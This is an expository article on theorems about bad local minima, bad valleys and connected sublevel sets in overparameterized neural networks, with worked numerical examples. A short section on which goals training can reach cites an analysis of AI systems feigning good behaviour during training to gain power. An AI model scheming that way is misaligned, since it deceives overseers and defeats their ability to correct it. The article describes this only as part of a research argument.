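# No-bad-local-minima and connected-sublevel-set theorems for overparameterized networks, and what they say about which goals training can reach

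## The loss surface and the question of which goals training can reach

The loss surface of a neural network, or loss landscape, is the graph of its training error over all possible settings of its adjustable numbers. Training starts at one point on this surface and moves downhill in small steps. A large network's surface has hills and hollows in many dimensions, and researchers long feared that training would get stuck in a hollow far above the lowest point. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, trace the study of this problem to the 1980s and quote Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who complained that others wrote as though getting trapped "were rarely a serious problem".

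Training has worked better in practice than was feared, and theorems published since about 2017 explain part of the reason. For networks with enough neurons, under conditions that differ from theorem to theorem, every starting point has a path along which the loss never increases and which reaches the lowest loss or comes arbitrarily close to it. Under stronger conditions, all the parameter settings with loss below any given value form one connected region. These results about optimization also bear on a dispute about which goals a trained system could come to have, since part of that dispute concerns what small steps that reduce the loss can produce.

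### Networks, training loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its building block is the neuron, which Petersen and Zech (2024) define in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* as a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and another number, called the bias, and applies a fixed function, called the activation, to the sum. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, and a layer's width is the number of neurons in it.

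Two activations matter most for the theorems. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns max(x, 0), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Leaky ReLU returns max(γx, x) for some γ between 0 and 1, so it shrinks negative numbers but keeps their sign. Some of the proofs require an activation whose input can be recovered from its output, which is true of leaky ReLU but not of ReLU.

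Training needs N examples, each an input xᵢ with a wanted output yᵢ. Write θ for the whole list of parameters and f(x; θ) for the network's output. The training loss is the average penalty over the examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The penalty ℓ is often the squared error when the network predicts numbers, and usually a logarithmic penalty (cross-entropy) when it sorts inputs into classes. Cross-entropy can approach zero as the network's outputs grow, without ever reaching it. Both penalties are convex in the outputs, so any local minimum with respect to the outputs is global. But the outputs depend on products of weights from different layers, so the loss need not be convex in the parameters.

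Gradient descent repeats the update θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L contains the slope of the loss in every parameter and α is a small step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random sample of examples at each step, which takes less computation but adds noise. ReLU has no slope at zero because it has a kink there. As *Mathematical analysis of the gradients in deep learning* (2025) explains, practitioners still train ReLU networks by using generalized gradients from standard software libraries.

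A network is overparameterized when it has more capacity than it needs to fit the data. The measure of this varies by theorem, but it is often the width of one layer compared with N.

### A loss with two parameters

The smallest useful example is a network with one hidden neuron and no activation function. It has an input weight w and an output weight v, and its single training example has an input and target output of 1. The network outputs vw on this example, so its squared error is L(v, w) = (1 − vw)². Sun and colleagues plot this surface as their first illustration.

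The loss is zero wherever vw = 1, which is a hyperbola with two branches. One passes through (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1), and the other is its mirror image, with both weights negative. These two infinitely long curves form the zero-loss set, which contains all the settings that fit the data exactly. In this example, the network computes the same function, which returns its input, whichever of these points training finds.

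The gradient is (−2w(1 − vw), −2v(1 − vw)). It vanishes only on the hyperbola and at the origin, where the loss is 1. Along the line v = w = t, the loss is (1 − t²)², which falls below 1 as soon as t moves away from 0. Along v = −w = t, it is (1 + t²)², which rises. The origin is therefore a saddle point, meaning a point with zero gradient from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

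Gradient descent works well from almost every starting point on this surface. From (2, 1), where the loss is 1, a single step with α = 0.1 moves the weights to (1.8, 0.6), where vw = 1.08 and the loss is 0.0064. The exception is the line v = −w. At (1, −1) the two slopes are equal and opposite, so the weights stay equal and opposite after every step. With small steps, they shrink towards the origin and the loss settles at 1, unless a perturbation, however small, moves them off the line.

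### Minima, sublevel sets and valleys

A local minimum is a point with no nearby point of lower loss. It is strict if every other nearby point has higher loss, and global if no point anywhere has lower loss. The points of the hyperbola are global minima, but none is strict, because each has neighbours along the curve with the same loss. A local minimum that is not global is a bad local minimum, also called "spurious" or "suboptimal".

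These terms all describe a point and its surroundings. To describe whole regions, we need the sublevel set, which contains all parameter settings whose loss is at most a chosen value c. If water filled the landscape up to height c, the sublevel set would be the ground under water. The set is connected if every two of its points can be joined by a continuous curve that stays inside it. Otherwise it consists of separate pieces. In the two-weight example, the loss is at most c when vw lies between 1 − √c and 1 + √c. For c = ¼ this gives two separate strips, one around each branch of the hyperbola. No curve inside the set joins them, because any path from positive to negative weights passes through a point where vw = 0, and the loss there is 1. Once c reaches 1, the set includes both axes, which join the strips into a single region.

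A bad valley is a connected piece of a sublevel set in which the loss cannot get arbitrarily close to its infimum. This definition, from Nguyen (2019), *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, also works for logarithmic penalties that have no minimum. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) instead defines a bad valley as a piece that contains no global minimum. The two-weight surface has no bad valley under either definition, because for small c its sublevel set has two pieces and each contains a branch of the zero-loss curve.

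A descent path is a continuous path on which the loss never rises. Venturi and colleagues observe that the loss has no bad valleys exactly when every point has a descent path to a global minimum. One direction follows immediately, because if every point has such a path, then every connected piece of every sublevel set contains an entire path and therefore a global minimum. *Spurious Valleys, NP-hardness, and Tractability of Sparse Matrix Factorization With Fixed Support* (2021) lists this direction as the lemma that earlier proofs relied on. Papers in this field spend most of their pages building paths because the lemma requires them.

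### Which property implies which

If every sublevel set is connected and the loss gets arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value, no bad valley exists, because each sublevel set is a single piece that contains points with near-lowest loss. The second condition can fail because Nguyen defines "lowest possible" over all conceivable outputs on the training examples, including outputs that a small network could not produce. Nguyen therefore proves both conditions. *Model Merging* (2026), a work on combining trained networks, also notes that connected sublevel sets prevent isolated bad valleys, and warns that Freeman and Bruna's early result, for networks with one hidden layer, is not a general theorem about deep ones. The absence of bad valleys does not imply that sublevel sets are connected, as the two strips around the hyperbola show.

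If a loss surface has no bad valleys, it also has no strict bad local minima. At a strict bad minimum with loss c, the sublevel set for c contains no other points nearby, so the point is itself a bad valley. Venturi and colleagues point out that symmetries already prevent strict minima in ReLU networks. For example, doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights coming out doesn't change the network's output. For these networks, the absence of bad valleys adds the exclusion of whole enclosed regions.

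Flat bad minima can remain. Sun and colleagues give an example that adds an unusual activation, φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8, to the two-weight network, so that the loss becomes (1 − vφ(w))². At (1, 1) the activation is zero and the loss is 1. Since φ is never positive, vφ(w) stays at or below zero as long as v is positive, and no nearby point has a loss below 1. So (1, 1) is a bad local minimum, flat in the direction of v. A path can still leave it without increasing the loss. With w held at 1, moving v from 1 to −1 keeps the loss at 1 because φ(1) = 0. With v then held at −1, raising w from 1 to about 3.83 steadily lowers the loss to zero. Similar paths start from all other points, so the surface has no bad valley even though it has infinitely many bad local minima.

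Sun and colleagues also discuss a weaker guarantee, the absence of bad basins. A bad basin is a closed, bounded region that contains no global minimum and lies lower than everything immediately around it. Ruling out bad valleys also rules out bad basins, but a surface without bad basins can still have a bad valley that extends to infinity.

The best-known slogan in the subject, "every local minimum is global", does not rule out valleys of that kind. Nguyen draws a curve for which the slogan is true but bad valleys exist. The function g(x) = 1 + (x² − 1)e^(−x²) has the same shape. Its only local minimum is the global one, g = 0 at x = 0. On either side the curve climbs to a peak of about 1.14 at x = ±√2 and then decreases towards 1. Gradient descent that starts at x = 2 moves outwards, where there is no local minimum, and lowers g at every step without ever getting below 1.

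Neither property implies the other, and *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) illustrates all four cases, in which a loss surface has bad minima, bad valleys, both or neither. Short summaries tend to blur the distinction. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that overparameterized networks have no "bad minima" under certain assumptions, but adds that some practical problems do have poor ones. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reports Nguyen's theorem as saying that all global minima lie in one connected set. Connectedness does not imply that there are no bad minima, and very wide networks can still have flat bad minima for some data.

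### What the surface does not settle about gradient descent

None of these properties alone guarantees that gradient descent succeeds. Saddle points are one obstacle, though on the two-weight surface gradient descent reaches the saddle only if it starts exactly on the line v = −w. The surface with the peculiar activation is worse. If gradient descent starts at v = 1, w = 1.5 and takes very small steps, w falls to 1, v falls only to about 0.94, and descent stops there with the loss at 1. The same happens from every nearby starting point. Lowering the loss further requires a negative v, and the local slope does not lead there.

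Connected sublevel sets do not solve this problem either. Nguyen ends with an example of a loss surface whose sublevel sets are all connected, but on which gradient descent from a bad starting point still diverges to infinity, with the loss always decreasing toward a poor value. A theorem about the surface establishes that a descent path exists, but gradient descent follows the locally steepest direction, which can lead elsewhere. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) states explicitly that it does not claim training would follow its low-loss paths.

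### The question about goals

A learned goal is a pattern in what a system pursues across situations, including ones absent from training. Suppose a delivery robot's practice routes all ended at a red door. The robot may have learned to go to the address or to go to red doors, and both goals fit its training record. They lead to different behaviour only in a building where the doors are another colour.

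Some people argue that training cannot produce certain goals. A goal might need several pieces of internal machinery and improve performance only once all of them are in place. A partial version would not improve performance, so a process that proceeds by small improving steps would not build even the first piece. *Scheming AIs* (2023), an analysis of whether AI systems would feign good behaviour during training in order to gain power, considers this argument but declines to rely on it. The argument amounts to a reachability constraint, which is a limit on which networks step-by-step training can reach, however low their loss.

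On the loss surface, the half-built machinery corresponds to a point from which no path leads downhill. The theorems seem to imply that wide networks have no such points. On one reading, this means that no goal compatible with low training loss is out of reach merely because its parts are useless on their own. On another, the theorems establish only that a descent path leads from every starting point to some low-loss parameter setting, and they leave open which setting, and therefore which goal, training reaches.

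## Bad local minima: where they vanish and where they survive

Theorists first proved that every local minimum is global for linear networks, which have no activation function. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, so a network with L layers outputs W_L⋯W₂W₁x. A linear network can compute only linear functions, however deep it is, and practitioners rarely use one. But its loss is still non-convex because the weights multiply each other, so theorists can use it to study how depth affects the loss surface separately from the effects of a nonlinear activation.

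### Linear networks

Baldi and Hornik proved the result in 1989 for squared error and one hidden layer, and conjectured that it holds for deeper networks. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved the conjecture for all depths and widths. His theorem requires that the network has no more outputs than inputs and that the data are not degenerate. With the inputs and targets as the columns of X and Y, this means that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank and that a matrix computed from them has distinct eigenvalues.

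A simpler proof, which Sun and colleagues credit to Lu and Kawaguchi, treats the product R = W_L⋯W₁ as the unknown. The layers can produce any matrix R whose rank (the number of independent directions in its output) is at most the width p of the narrowest layer, so training amounts to minimizing ‖Y − RX‖² over those matrices. The proof shows that this problem has no bad local minima, and that every local minimum in the weights has the same loss as some local minimum in R.

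A small example shows why the problem in R has no bad minima. Suppose a network with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden neuron has to map (1, 0) to (3, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1). With one neuron, R has rank at most 1, so it can't fit both examples. If the network has learned only the second, its summed squared error is 9 and its gradient is zero, but this point is a saddle. If we rotate the neuron's input weights by an angle φ towards the first input and refit its output weights as we go, the error is 9 − 8 sin²φ. It falls steadily as φ increases from 0 to 90°, where it reaches 1, the lowest error that rank 1 allows.

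The step from R back to the weights is harder, because small changes to the weights sometimes cannot produce every small change to R. In *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, Laurent and von Brecht (2017) prove that every local minimum is still global for any convex, differentiable penalty and any data, provided that the narrowest layer is the input or the output. Suppose the output is at least as wide as the input. At a local minimum, all the partial derivatives are zero. If the layers before the last preserve every input direction, the derivative for the last layer can be zero only if the gradient with respect to R is zero, and by convexity the point is then a global minimum. If those layers map some input direction to zero, then some weights after them multiply zero, and we can change these weights slightly without changing R. Each changed setting is also a local minimum, so its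 derivatives are zero too, and subtracting one set of equations from another shows that the gradient with respect to R is again zero.

The penalty has to be differentiable. Laurent and von Brecht give a counter-example with one input weight w and two output weights a and b, where the outputs are wa and wb and the penalty is |wa| + max(1 − wb, 0). At w = 0, a = 1, b = 0 the penalty is 1. After any small change, a is still near 1 and b near 0, so |wa| is at least as large as wb and the penalty cannot fall below 1. This point is therefore a local minimum, even though the outputs (0, 1) would give a penalty of 0.

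Depth also makes the saddles flatter. Kawaguchi showed that with two or more hidden layers, some saddles have no direction of negative curvature, so a method that uses only slope and curvature cannot find a way down from there. The three-weight loss (1 − xyz)² has such a saddle at the origin. Moving all three weights to 0.1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.998, while the same move on the two-weight surface (1 − vw)² lowers it to 0.980.

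In 2015, Choromanska and colleagues tried another approach to ReLU networks. They converted the loss into the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet, and showed that above a certain loss the number of local minima drops exponentially. The conversion required seven assumptions, several of which they called unrealistic. One is that the set of active neurons doesn't depend on the input. Kawaguchi points out that the resulting formula doesn't include the targets, so the loss would be the same whatever the network was supposed to learn. He dropped five of the assumptions and weakened the other two, but those two still average out the ReLUs and leave a linear network.

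### The 1995 claim and the gap in its proof

For nonlinear networks, the best-known result was much older. Yu and Chen (1995), in *On the local minima free condition of backpropagation learning*, studied networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, whose activation 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They argued that with about as many neurons as training examples, every suboptimal resting point of training is unstable, and from this they derived a condition for having no local minima. Later writers restated the claim more simply, saying that every local minimum of the squared error is global if the hidden layer has at least N neurons and some input coordinate has a different value in every example. A 1996 survey listed the claim among the field's main results, and *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2017) presents its own theorems, which cover a large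 class of minima, as a generalization to any depth.

The argument relies on the network's outputs being linear in the output weights when the hidden layer is fixed. If the hidden layer's responses to the N examples are linearly independent, some choice of output weights fits all N targets. Because the squared error is convex in those weights, moving straight towards that choice steadily lowers the loss to zero. If the responses are dependent, an arbitrarily small change to the hidden weights can make them independent, provided the layer has N sigmoid neurons. So from any point, after at most a tiny perturbation, there is a strictly descending path to a global minimum.

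Yu and Chen's mistake, according to Sun and colleagues, was the last step, where they concluded that no bad local minimum exists. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with the surface from the previous section, (1 − vφ(w))² with the unusual activation φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8, which has a flat bad minimum at v = 1, w = 1, where the loss is 1. Perturbing w to 1.1 raises the loss slightly, to 1.0025. Lowering v from there strictly decreases the loss until it reaches zero at v = −800, so the surface has the property that Yu and Chen proved. But the loss along this path drops below 1 only after v has passed zero, one unit from its starting value, so the starting point can still be a local minimum.

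### Three examples are enough

The claim could still have been true despite the gap in its proof, and Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, at first hoped to prove it. They found separate proofs for one and two training examples. Their attempt with three examples and three neurons failed, and how it failed led them to a counterexample.

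One can check a version of it by hand. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the targets are 0, 3 and 0, and the network has any number of sigmoid neurons. Every input weight is 0, every bias is −2, and the output weights are positive and add up to about 8.39. The sigmoid of −2 is about 0.119, so the network outputs 1 for every input, and its mean squared error is 2. The sigmoid curves upwards to the left of zero. After any small change to the weights and biases, every neuron still operates in that region and has a positive output weight, so the output at the middle input cannot exceed the average of the outputs at the two ends. Among all triples that obey this restriction, (1, 1, 1) is the closest to (0, 3, 0). The restriction holds for any number of neurons, so no small change lowers the loss, even though a network with three or more neurons can fit the data exactly.

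Ding and colleagues prove this much more generally, under conditions that vary by theorem. In the table, d is the number of inputs, and "almost all" means all except a set of measure zero. Data drawn at random from a smooth distribution would fall in that set with probability zero.

| Activation | Training inputs | Labels | Network | Bad local minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, slope and curvature all non-zero at some point, and smooth around it (sigmoid, softplus, Swish) | Almost all, with N ≥ 3 and d²/2 + 3d/2 < N | Some | Any depth and width, with at least two neurons in the last hidden layer | Exist |
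| Sigmoid | Almost all, with d = 1 and N > 5 | A set of positive measure | One hidden layer of at least N neurons, one output | Exist |
| Linear on some interval (ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU) | Almost all, with N > d + 1 | Almost all | Every hidden layer wider than the input, and able to fit the data | Exist |
| Analytic, non-zero at 0, slope never zero (sigmoid) | Two distinct inputs, d = 1 | Any | One hidden layer of at least two neurons | None |

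The result in the first row covers nearly every activation, in the sense that any continuous function lies arbitrarily close to one that qualifies. But for given inputs, the labels that the construction needs form a set of measure zero, and the minimum may disappear if they shift slightly. The result therefore refutes the 1995 claim, which was about all labels, but leaves open whether real data ever produce such a minimum. In the second row's result, labels drawn at random have some chance of producing one, though only for a single input, a single output and the sigmoid.

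The theorem about smooth activations requires more inputs than some standard datasets contain. Ding and colleagues consider this condition mild, because practical datasets can contain more than d² examples. But for images of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784 and the theorem requires more than 308,504 examples. MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits in that format, has 60,000 for training, so the theorem does not apply to it or to datasets of similar size and dimension.

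Activations with a straight piece give the most robust bad minima. In the example with targets 0, 3 and 0, the sigmoids can be replaced with ReLU neurons that have input weight 0, bias 1 and positive output weights adding up to 1. Every neuron is active on all three inputs and remains so after a small change, so every nearby network computes a straight line on the data. The best line is the constant 1, which the network already produces, so no small change reduces the error. The same construction works for almost any labels, because almost none lie exactly on a straight line. According to Ding and colleagues, He and co-workers showed in 2020 that networks with piecewise linear activations have bad minima. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) had constructed some for certain smooth activations as well, but with only two neurons and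 three specially chosen data points. It also contains a theorem on linear networks much like that of Laurent and von Brecht, and the contrast between these results points to the nonlinearity as the cause of the bad minima.

Ding and colleagues conclude that the absence of bad minima may not explain why overparameterization helps. They do not infer that wide networks are hard to train.

### Repairs that move the trap to infinity

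Changing the network can also eliminate bad local minima. Sun and colleagues describe a 2018 construction by Liang and co-authors for binary classification. It adds one neuron that connects the input directly to the output and contributes a·exp(w·x + b), and it adds a penalty λa²/2 to the loss. Every local minimum of the modified loss is then a global minimum, where the original network, without the extra neuron, also has its lowest loss.

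The main step uses gᵢ, the slope of the loss in the network's output on example i. Where the gradient is zero, the derivative in a gives Σgᵢ exp(w·xᵢ + b) + λa = 0, and the derivative in b gives a·Σgᵢ exp(w·xᵢ + b) = 0. Multiplying the first equation by a and subtracting the second leaves λa² = 0, so a = 0 and the added neuron contributes nothing to the output. But at a local minimum with a = 0, changing w and b slightly doesn't change the loss, so the derivative in a must also be zero at all nearby values of w and b. For distinct inputs this is possible only if every gᵢ is zero, which means that no change in any single output would lower the loss.

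This calculation doesn't depend on what the original network looks like, which should make us suspicious. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling, who extended the construction to regression and to more than two classes, pointed out that the modified surface can have new paths that lead from the old minimum off to infinity.

The simplest case is a single ReLU with one training example and the loss (1 − max(w, 0))². For negative w the neuron is inactive, so the loss stays at 1 and its slope is zero. With the extra neuron the loss becomes (1 − max(w, 0) − a·e^b)² + a²/2, where b stands for the whole exponent. Starting from w = −1 and a = b = 0, gradient descent with small steps never moves w. It raises b without limit, while a first grows and then shrinks so that a·e^b approaches 1. By the time b reaches 3, a is about 0.05 and the modified loss is near 0.001, but the original neuron still outputs 0, so its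 own loss is still 1. The extra neuron removes the bad minimum, but gradient descent from the same starting point still fails to train the original network, even though the modified loss keeps falling.

Parameters can escape to infinity even when the loss has not been modified. The linear loss (1 − xyz)² has no bad local minima, but Sun and colleagues point to the sequence (−1/k, √k, 1/k), along which the loss decreases towards 1 as k grows. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) recounts a similar case for XOR, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Researchers had reported local minima in this problem, but later proofs showed that these lie at infinite parameter values and that a strictly descending path leads from every finite point to the global minimum.

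A later construction by Liang, Sun and Srikant rules out both problems. It uses a carefully chosen penalty on large weights and at least N + 1 neurons with the activation max(z, 0)², which hardly anyone uses. The penalty makes the loss grow without bound in every direction, so no descending path can run off to infinity. Every local minimum also classifies all the training examples correctly.

### Plateaus made from smaller networks

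Fukumizu and Amari found a general source of bad minima two decades before the 1995 claim was refuted. Their construction starts from a network whose gradient is zero and replaces one hidden neuron with two copies that have the same input weights and bias. One copy gets a share λ of the old output weight, and the other gets the share 1 − λ. For every λ, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is also zero, so one zero-gradient point of the small network becomes a line of such points in the larger one.

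They also worked out which points on the line are minima when the small network is at a local minimum with positive curvature in every direction. The answer depends on a matrix computed from the data and the duplicated neuron. If the matrix is positive definite, the points with λ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest are saddles. If it is negative definite, the reverse is true. If it has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line is a saddle.

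The sigmoid example with targets 0, 3 and 0 follows the pattern of the positive definite case. With two neurons, any positive shares of the total output weight 8.39 give a bad minimum. If the shares are instead 1.5 and −0.5, the network still outputs 1 everywhere and the loss is still 2, but the neuron with the negative weight can bend the output downwards. When the two input weights rise from 0 to 0.2 and 0.6, the neurons' slopes roughly cancel, the outputs at both ends drop below 1, and the loss falls to about 1.95. The network can therefore escape the bad minimum, but its weights must first move some distance while the loss stays at 2.

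Fukumizu and Amari thought this was one cause of the long plateaus common in training curves. The stretch of minima attracts the parameters, and the noise from updating on one example at a time makes them drift along it until they reach the stretch of saddles and the loss drops.

*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) extends the analysis to any number of copies of a neuron, for networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation and squared error. Splitting a neuron at a saddle produces only saddles. Splitting one at a minimum produces either saddles alone or a mixture of minima and saddles, except in degenerate cases where the loss is insensitive to that neuron. Widening a network this way therefore nearly always turns at least part of a bad minimum into saddles, from which the loss can decrease.

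Widening a network does not always remove its bad local minima. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, study ReLU networks without biases that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, with the loss averaged over all Gaussian inputs instead of a finite training set. They construct a teacher with two inputs and three hidden neurons for which the student has a bad local minimum at every width from three upwards. When all output weights are positive, a student with two inputs and zero gradient has at most twice as many distinct neuron directions as the teacher has neurons, so in a very wide student most neurons share a direction with others. The theorems for networks with at least N neurons do not cover this case, because no finite network can have one neuron for each of infinitely many inputs. The existence of such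 minima does not establish how often training ends in them. In simulations with a teacher and a student, *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) reports that training did end in such minima when the two networks had equal width, and that two extra neurons in the student strongly suppressed them.

Zimmermann and colleagues remove their bad minima with a skip connection, a trainable linear map from the input to the output. A ReLU is the sum of an absolute-value term and a linear term, max(z, 0) = |z|/2 + z/2, and the skip connection takes over the linear term. Every local minimum at which the student's output weights are non-negative then has zero loss, provided that the teacher has positive output weights, its neuron directions lie in a plane, and the student is at least as wide as the teacher. Generative AI did much of the proof search, and the proofs are formally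 verified in the proof checker Lean.

Sun and colleagues report a theorem for deep networks with any continuous activation and a convex penalty, trained on N examples. If the last hidden layer has at least N neurons and some input coordinate takes a different value in every example, no bad local minimum is strict. Any bad minimum that remains therefore has other points of equal loss arbitrarily close to it.

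## Why one wide layer removes bad valleys

In a deep network with one sufficiently wide layer, there is always a descent path out of a flat bad minimum. Nguyen proved this in 2019 by using spare neurons to construct the path.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem is about fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives the outputs of all neurons in the previous layer. It has five conditions:

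- The N training inputs are all different.
- The penalty is convex in the network's outputs.
- The activation is piecewise linear with at least two pieces, and strictly monotonic. Leaky ReLU qualifies, but ReLU does not, because it is flat for negative inputs.
- At least one hidden layer has N or more neurons.
- From the layer after the wide one up to the output, each layer is strictly narrower than the one before it.

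The layers before the wide one can have any width. With 1,000 training examples, a network with hidden layers of 20, 1, 1,000, 300 and 50 neurons and 10 outputs meets the conditions, even though all its information passes through a single neuron. If the layers of 300 and 50 neurons swap places, the network no longer meets them. When the wide layer is the last hidden layer, the condition on later widths holds automatically.

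Under these conditions the loss has no bad valleys.

### Building the path

The construction is easiest to follow with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron produces a list of N numbers, one for each training example, and the network's outputs on the training set are a weighted sum of these lists. As in Yu and Chen's argument, N linearly independent lists are enough to produce any outputs. If there are fewer independent lists, some neurons are redundant because their lists are weighted sums of the others. The proof changes the redundant neurons to supply the missing independent lists, without changing the loss along the way.

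Suppose the training inputs are 1 and 2, with targets 1 and 0. The network has two leaky-ReLU neurons with slope 0.1 for negative numbers, each with input weight 1, bias 0 and output weight 0.1. Each neuron outputs 1 for the first input and 2 for the second, so the network outputs 0.2 and 0.4, and the sum of squared errors is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. Changing only the output weights cannot reduce this error. If they add up to s, the network outputs s and 2s, and the error (1 − s)² + 4s² is smallest at s = 0.2, which is their current sum.

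The path begins by moving the redundant neuron's output weight to the other neuron. As the output weights go from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.2, 0), their sum stays the same, so the loss stays at 0.8. The same move works for more complicated redundancies. For example, if a neuron's responses equal twice those of neuron A minus those of neuron B, its output weight v can shrink to zero while A's grows by 2v and B's falls by v.

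The second neuron now has no influence on the output, so its bias can change freely. Lowering the bias to −1.5 leaves the loss at 0.8 and changes the neuron's responses to −0.05 and 0.5, which are not a multiple of 1 and 2. The two neurons' responses are therefore linearly independent, so the output weights (5/6, −10/3) can fit both targets exactly. Moving the output weights to these values in a straight line also moves the outputs in a straight line, from (0.2, 0.4) to (1, 0). At a fraction t of the way, both errors are 1 − t times their original size, and the loss is 0.8(1 − t)².

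| Leg of the path | Output weights | Second bias | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shift the output weight | (0.2, 0) | 0 | 0.8 throughout |
| Change the idle neuron | (0.2, 0) | −1.5 | 0.8 throughout |
| Move the outputs to the targets | (5/6, −10/3) | −1.5 | Falls from 0.8 to 0 |

Gradient descent would not follow this path, since two identical neurons with equal output weights receive identical updates and stay identical.

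Any second bias except 0 would have worked, but some choices make the path much longer. With a bias of 0.01, the two lists are almost proportional, and fitting the targets requires output weights of −201 and 200. The theorem does not limit how far the parameters may have to move.

With N examples and only r independent lists, a layer of at least N neurons has at least N − r redundant ones, and each of them in turn can supply one more independent list. Nguyen has to show that a suitable bias always exists, and the proof depends on the activation. Suppose that the examples give a redundant neuron N different weighted inputs, but that no bias takes its list outside the span of the others. Some fixed weighted sum of its responses would then be zero for every bias, so the activation would equal a weighted sum of shifted copies of itself. A linear activation does have this property, since z = 2(z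 − 1) − (z − 2), but a piecewise linear activation with a kink does not. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, for example, the middle response of a linear neuron is the average of the other two, whatever its bias. A leaky-ReLU neuron with input weight 1 and bias −2 responds with −0.1, 0 and 1, and 0 is not the average of −0.1 and 1.

On the last part of the path, convexity keeps the loss from rising above its starting value. At any point on a straight line between two sets of outputs, a convex loss is at most the corresponding weighted average of its values at the ends. With cross-entropy, no outputs have zero loss, so the line leads instead to outputs whose loss is as low as we like.

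The same construction leads out of the bad local minimum with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 0, 3 and 0, so that minimum does not lie in a bad valley. Suppose three leaky-ReLU neurons each have input weight 0, bias 1 and output weight 1/3. As before, the network outputs 1 everywhere, and no small change lowers the loss of 2. Because the neurons respond identically, we can shift all the output weight to the first one, then change the other two neurons' input weights to 1 and their biases to 0 and 1, all without changing the loss. The three neurons' lists of responses to the inputs are now (1, 1, 1), (−0.1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2). These are independent, so moving the output weights along a straight line takes the loss to zero.

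### The layers before and after the wide one

In a deeper network, the examples must still be distinguishable when they reach the wide layer. A leaky ReLU maps different numbers to different numbers, so almost every setting of the earlier weights keeps the examples apart. If the starting weights merge two examples, a tiny perturbation separates them. This may raise the loss slightly, but Nguyen defines a valley by a loss strictly below some level, so a small enough increase keeps the loss below that level.

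If more layers follow the wide one, the last leg has to change the outputs through them. The proof first moves their weight matrices to full rank at constant loss, then works backwards from the desired outputs. Because the matrices have full rank and each later layer is narrower than the one before it, some set of responses in the earlier layer produces the weighted inputs required in the later one. Inverting the activation gives the weighted inputs behind those responses. This continues back to the layer just above the wide one. That layer's weights can produce any required inputs because the N lists are independent. The proof moves the outputs in a straight line by changing only this layer's weights and biases, which generally follow a curve.

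The backward calculation fails with ReLU. Suppose the final layer adds the outputs of two neurons and the desired sum is −1. Two leaky-ReLU neurons with slope 0.1 can each output −0.5 if their weighted inputs are −5. Two ReLU neurons cannot output a negative number, so no change in the layers below them will give −1. ReLU also maps all negative numbers to zero, so it can merge different examples as they pass through the layers, and a tiny perturbation may not separate them.

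For ReLU, Nguyen therefore requires at least N neurons in every hidden layer. The proof repeats the first two legs in each layer, starting at the bottom. Spare neurons in the first layer make its N lists independent, so the second layer receives a different input for each example, and the same steps can be repeated up to the last hidden layer. After that, only the output weights have to change, and the proof never inverts an activation. The network must be much larger, however. With a million examples and ten hidden layers, this theorem requires at least ten million hidden neurons, whereas the one for leaky ReLU requires a million in one layer and modest numbers in the others.

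Nguyen reports that earlier work with two co-authors needed only N hidden neurons in total across all layers, if the network had suitable skip connections, which carry signals past intermediate layers. That result requires smooth (real analytic) activations and so excludes ReLU and leaky ReLU. Nguyen leaves open whether depth alone could remove bad valleys from nonlinear networks whose layers all have far fewer than N neurons.

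### One neuron too few

Other theorems drop some of these conditions but reach a weaker conclusion. Li, Ding and Sun (2020) prove in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* that a network with N neurons in its last hidden layer has no bad basins, for any continuous activation and any widths of the other layers. This implies the result on strict minima that Sun and colleagues report, but it does not rule out bad valleys that extend to infinity.

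Their proof starts with smooth activations whose value and first N derivatives at zero are non-zero. With these activations, almost every setting of the hidden weights gives N independent lists, so Yu and Chen's descending paths also exist in deep networks. Other continuous activations are limits of these, and the absence of bad basins carries over to the limit.

ReLU networks do not always have these descending paths. With one example and one ReLU neuron, the loss (1 − v·max(w, 0))² equals 1 for every negative w. A path from w = −1 has to cross this flat region before it can descend, and so does a path from any point close to it.

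| Source | Activation | Layers that need N neurons | Widths of other layers | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Strictly monotonic and piecewise linear, with a kink | Any one hidden layer | Strictly decreasing after the wide layer | Bad valleys |
| Nguyen | ReLU and others that are not sums of their own shifted copies | Every hidden layer | None left | Bad valleys |
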